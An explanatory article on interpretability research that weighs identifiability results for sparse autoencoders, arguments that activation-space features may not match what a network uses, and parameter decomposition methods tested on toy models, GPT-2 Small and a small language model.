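One model uses non-negative activations and an energy cost, much like the autoencoder of Dorrell and colleagues. It assumes equal numbers of neurons and latent variables. Within each class, the latent variables are independent and follow exponential distributions, which take no negative values and have a variance equal to the squared mean. Training must keep the total variance within classes fixed, or it could lower the energy by shrinking all the activations.

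Suppose two independent latent variables each have a mean and variance of 1 within some class. A neuron that reads their sum has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so its energy, or average squared activation, is 2² + 2 = 6. Two neurons that read one variable each have the same total variance, but their total energy is only 2 + 2 = 4. A neuron that read the difference would have a mean of 0 and an energy of only 2, but the difference can be negative and activations can't. The lowest-energy solution therefore gives each neuron one latent variable. Nested variables such as "dog" and "animal" violate the independence assumption, because they aren't independent within a class that also contains other animals.

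In the synthetic test, a fixed nonlinear network mixed five latent variables, and a second network learned to sort the results into 100 classes. The score is the average correlation between each latent variable and the neuron matched to it. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 runs scored at least 0.90 within a million training steps. With weight decay at 0.03, all 10 did. Zhou and Klindt then changed one assumption at a time:

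| Change | Average correlation with the matched neuron |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.994 |
| Moderately dependent latent variables within each class | 0.968 |
| Gamma distributions instead of exponential ones | 0.990 |
| Log-normal distributions instead of exponential ones | 0.668 |
| Signs flipped for 10% of latent values | 0.770 |
| Signs flipped for 50% of latent values | 0.049 |
| Activations may be negative | 0.968 |
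| No weight decay | 0.829 |

The result for negative activations is hard to explain because rotating the activations doesn't change their total energy. Without the non-negativity constraint, the energy penalty therefore doesn't favour one variable per neuron. Something else in training must favour it, perhaps the optimizer, which adjusts each weight separately. The theorem describes a real tendency in these small networks but may not give the main reason for it.

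The other way to remove the mixing is to assume that at most k latent variables are active at once. This approach allows more latent variables than activations. It also requires that the labels depend on the latent variables only through a smaller set of linear combinations, whose matrix has spark greater than 2k (any 2k of its columns are linearly independent). Zhou and Klindt prove that the trained network preserves those combinations, so each activation vector has only one k-sparse code. They present this as an explanation of why SAEs work.

 

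In this theorem, however, the compression comes from the labels, so the theorem doesn't apply if a task depends on more independent combinations of variables than the layer has units. An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and Hillar and Sommer's guarantee for dictionary learning requires varied data, which Zhou and Klindt don't assume.

One experiment compared supervised and unsupervised recovery of 16 latent variables from eight activations, with one to three variables active per input. A supervised sparse solver recovered the variables almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning, given the correct width, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active, and less when two or three were. The one-variable case is the easiest because each input isolates a single variable.

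### Neurons shared between networks and brains

Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction on real networks, that if two systems have both recovered the true variables, a neuron that cleanly represents one variable in one system should have a counterpart in the other. For each neuron, they measured an automated interpretability score and the highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other system.

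Across all 12 ordered pairs of four image networks, more interpretable neurons had closer counterparts in the other network. The pattern was weaker in three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama), tested on the 100,000 most frequent single words in Wikipedia. The researchers also compared 110 neurons from one macaque with 58 from another, recorded while the animals viewed 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and the closeness of the counterpart was not statistically significant in either direction (0.158, p = 0.099; and 0.135, p = 0.31).

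This is weak evidence that networks recover latent variables. As with agreement between training runs, the shared neurons could represent any simple pattern that is common in the images. The tests also concern individual neurons, so they provide little evidence about components that an SAE finds in superposition.

### Activations contain more than the network uses

Even if training puts the latent variables into the activations linearly, a decomposition could still find components that the later layers ignore. Bilal Chughtai and a coauthor at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, make this argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which give a short description of the activations, from *features of the model*, which give the simplest description of the network's computation.

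A two-neuron layer shows that NMF can have a unique solution whose components aren't the variables the network uses. Let the neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the rest of the network use only their sum, |x|. The input 3 gives the activations (3, 0), and −3 gives (0, 3). Each input activates at most one neuron, so the data are separable, and NMF has exactly one solution, with one component for positive numbers and another for negative numbers. But the later layers respond identically to 3 and −3, because they use only |x|, which neither component represents.

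The next layer can read |x| linearly by adding the two activations. But the activations aren't |x| times a fixed direction, so |x| can't be an entry in a dictionary that reconstructs them. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the general point that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a dictionary for its activations.

Chughtai and a coauthor use a similar example, in which ten neurons together approximate x² but only one of the ten dimensions affects the output. They imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, with ten neurons for each. A decomposition might find thousands of directions that look roughly interpretable, because they respond to the inputs of some function, without finding the directions that the next layer uses.

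Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the network never learned to use. Suppose a network takes pairs of numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. An SAE would describe the curve, though the curve plays no part in the computation. Even if the network uses the curve, it may divide the curve differently from the SAE. The SAE might cover it with 500 short segments, while the network uses 100 directions and represents some stretches much more finely than others.

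The problem also affects the earlier example of conjunctions, with its 18 separate variables and 81 pairs. We can compare sparsity scores to find which dictionary describes the activations more economically, but the later layers might use the other one. Even a perfect solution to the identifiability problem wouldn't help, because the activations don't contain information about which dictionary the later layers use.

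### What replies and interventions add

Several readers thought the title too strong. One replied to the post that it is useful to know that a network represents "red" and "square", even if the network combines them differently from the SAE. A researcher could still find the effect of "red", this reader argued, by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". One of the post's authors answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly, and that a decomposition is supposed to work out how to combine them. The same author agreed that the post's examples are not conclusive.

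Another reader tried the x² example and pointed out that gradients solve it, because the gradient of the output with respect to the activations always points along the one direction that matters. In the two-neuron example, that direction is (1, 1), which reads |x|. This works because there is a single output, computed linearly. There are methods that combine activations and gradients in larger networks, but according to the post, a related penalty was brittle and hard to train.

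Transcoders and crosscoders use information from more than one place in the network, but this helps to a limited extent. If a layer only rotates its input, a curve in the data that the network doesn't use appears both before and after the layer, so a transcoder would still find components for it. The post accepts this criticism.

The most direct check is to change a component and see whether the output changes as expected. This can expose a component that doesn't affect the output. But removing a component can't show that it is a variable the later layers use. In the two-neuron example, setting the component for positive numbers to zero changes the output for every positive input, so that component would pass the test.

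Swapping the components is more informative. Replacing (3, 0) with (0, 3) leaves the output at 3, which shows that the later layers treat the two components as interchangeable. To test whether a network distinguishes "red triangle" from "red square", researchers could likewise swap one for the other and check whether anything that should depend only on colour changes.

Interventions also have to use the right direction. If "red" is (2, 0) and "triangle" is (1, 1), the vector (0.5, −0.5) measures the strength of "red" exactly, because its inner product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. But adding that vector to the activations raises "red" by 0.5 and lowers "triangle" by 0.5. Changing "red" alone requires adding a multiple of (2, 0). A vector that measures a variable well can therefore be the wrong one to add, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that the network lacks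 the variable. A successful intervention doesn't prove that the direction matches the network's variable exactly, because a nearby direction may have almost the same effect.

### Decomposing the weights instead

*Parameter decomposition* looks for the parts of a network in its weights, which determine how it uses its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require four things of the components:

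1. *They add up to the network.* If θ is the list of all the weights, then θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C.
2. *Few are necessary on any one input.*
3. *The rest are removable in any combination.* Removing some or all of them, fully or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged.
4. *Each is simple.* Otherwise, the whole network could count as one component.

The method replaces the assumption that activations are sums of latent variables with another linearity assumption, that the network's mechanisms are sums in weight space. The network's output can still depend on those weights in a very nonlinear way.

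In the earlier example with three variables in two dimensions, the matrix that stores the variables has the columns (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). Keeping one column and setting the others to zero gives a component, and the three components add up to the matrix. Each component is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which takes the dot product of its input with a direction v and writes the result along a direction u. When only the first variable is active, the other two components multiply zeros, so removing them doesn't change the output.

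The third requirement excludes a trivial solution, a lookup table with a separate component for each training example. Each component would be a set of weights invented to give the right output for its example, and it would be the only one counted as necessary for that example. This solution fails when someone switches on the components for other examples, because they interfere with the output.

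Three versions of the method differ mainly in how they decide which components are necessary. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes the first two. The attribution-based version estimates each component's effect on the output and keeps the most influential ones, with the average number kept set in advance. The stochastic version uses rank-one pieces called subcomponents. It trains a second network to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is therefore left unchanged, while training may remove any amount of one with an importance of 0. The adversarial version also searches for the multipliers that do the most damage.

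### Tests where the mechanism is known

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models even when they are in superposition, span several dimensions or don't line up with individual neurons, attention heads or layers. Splitting occurred in the stochastic version when the penalty on importance was too high. It largely disappeared after a change to how the importance network trains, so it may have come more from the training than from the idea of parameter decomposition.

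Christensen and Smith applied the stochastic version to a small transformer that had to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat whatever followed it. This takes two steps. At the token after the first copy, the model must record which token came before. At the final token, it must use that record to locate the earlier position and copy the identity of the token there. The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six attention matrices they analysed needed one subcomponent each. The matrix that carries the token's identity needed 11, probably because one direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens. Those 11 subcomponents arguably form a single mechanism, which the method split because it limits each subcomponent to rank one.

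Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small, using 96 subcomponents and two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and the other Tiger Woods to golf. Suppressing the subcomponents specific to one athlete sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for him, with little effect on the other athlete. With the Tiger Woods subcomponents suppressed, the model still named him when asked for golf's most famous athlete. This is good evidence that those weights affect the facts, but two sentences are too few to show how the network divides its knowledge in general. With so little data, a decomposition may also form a new circuit from weights that the sentences don't use. Christensen and Smith added a loss to discourage this.

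### The adversarial version on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were necessary at each position in the text. The table shows the model's prediction loss with different subcomponents switched on. The last column shows how much of the original training it took to reach the same loss.

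| Subcomponents used | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

Adding random amounts of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents improves the predictions, so together they still have some effect. A search also finds combinations of them that make the predictions worse. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions (a measure of difference that is zero when they match) was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. The decomposition therefore doesn't fully meet its own third requirement.

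Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness to an adversary is too strict a requirement. In superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel, but an adversary could remove only the circuits with negative errors and leave a large positive total. Their evaluation partly avoids this by making the adversary use the same multipliers for a whole batch of text, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

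The weight decomposition does better on another test of faithfulness. The researchers replaced all the MLP layers with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, some raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. Transcoders trained this way raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations already altered by earlier transcoders. The decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings. It was less accurate than the best transcoders under their training conditions, but it seems to have learned less that works only under those conditions.

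Interventions support treating some of the individual subcomponents as the network's own variables. In one prompt, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In another test, the researchers rewrote the output direction of one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked as their interpretation of the subcomponent predicted, but they say they chose a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

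### Merging and splitting in weight space

Two unrelated mechanisms can merge into one rank-one subcomponent if they write along the same direction u, because their sum, uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, is still rank one. A penalty on the number of necessary subcomponents does not favor separating them if they are never needed together. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where one subcomponent served two unrelated purposes depending on the sign of its input.

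Their remedy is a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. For a subcomponent that is fully necessary at N positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to N·log₂(1 + N). Ignoring the constant factor, one subcomponent used 1,000 times adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two used 500 times each add about 8,970 together, so the penalty favours separating the mechanisms.

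Weight decomposition can also split a single mechanism. In the two-neuron example, the output weights (1, 1) produce |x|. They are also the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are needed for positive and negative inputs respectively. With or without the split, each input needs one subcomponent. The unused half outputs zero, so an adversary can't exploit it. The frequency penalty then favors the split, and decomposing the weights would return the same two pieces as decomposing the activations. One could defend that result, since the network does compute |x| in two halves, but the later layers use |x| itself.

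Nested variables can split in the same way. Suppose a mechanism reads the direction d for "dog", and every dog is either a labrador or a poodle, with directions l and p. All three directions are perpendicular to each other, and all strengths are 1. The direction d is the sum of (d + l − p)/2 and (d − l + p)/2, which read 1 and 0 on a labrador (d + l), and 0 and 1 on a poodle (d + p). Two breed-specific mechanisms can therefore replace the general one. They meet all four requirements and again incur a lower frequency penalty.

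Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method avoids splitting in principle as well as in practice, because specialized subcomponents would interfere with one another. These examples show that such interference isn't guaranteed, though it does appear when strengths vary independently. If a dog of strength 1 has a labrador strength of 0.5, the two specialized subcomponents take the values 0.75 and 0.25, so both are necessary and the split incurs a larger penalty. Freely varying strengths kept TopK SAEs from splitting general variables in much the same way.

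Experiments suggest that weight decomposition is less prone to splitting components than transcoders are. When the number of subcomponents available to the weight decomposition varied from half to four times the main setting, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the components they had. In a second test, which compared directions across dictionary sizes, 57% of the components in a small transcoder had several matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for the weight decomposition. This result is less convincing because the weight decompositions had few close matches of any kind.

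A stable count also doesn't settle how finely to divide the network. The researchers note in their training advice that too weak a frequency penalty produces fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings. The division now depends on the penalty's strength instead of the dictionary's width. Grouping subcomponents from different matrices into larger components adds another setting, which the researchers didn't tune carefully.

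### No uniqueness theorem for the weights

No version of parameter decomposition seems to have a theorem giving the conditions under which its solution is unique. Many different sets of components add up to the same weights, just as many pairs of A and S satisfy X = AS for activations. The other requirements rule out some of these sets, but the examples above show that they can still allow more than one.

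Agreement between training runs is low too. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each direction or subcomponent with the most similar one in a run with a different random seed. Before training, the average similarity was about 0.13 for directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents.

| What they compared | Average similarity between seeds |
| --- | --- |
| Output directions of subcomponents | 0.48 |
| Input directions of subcomponents | 0.52 |
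| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output | 0.81 |

The similarity of two whole subcomponents is so low partly because it is the product of their input and output similarities. But even when compared separately, the input and output directions match far less closely than those of ordinary transcoders. The weight decomposition does badly by the standard that Nelson and colleagues call a bare minimum.

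Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much disagreement between runs matters. They suspect that one network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as neural networks can implement the same behaviour in many ways. If so, some of the disagreement would come from the network itself, and researchers would have to say which of the network's computations a decomposition preserves before they could call its components the network's own.
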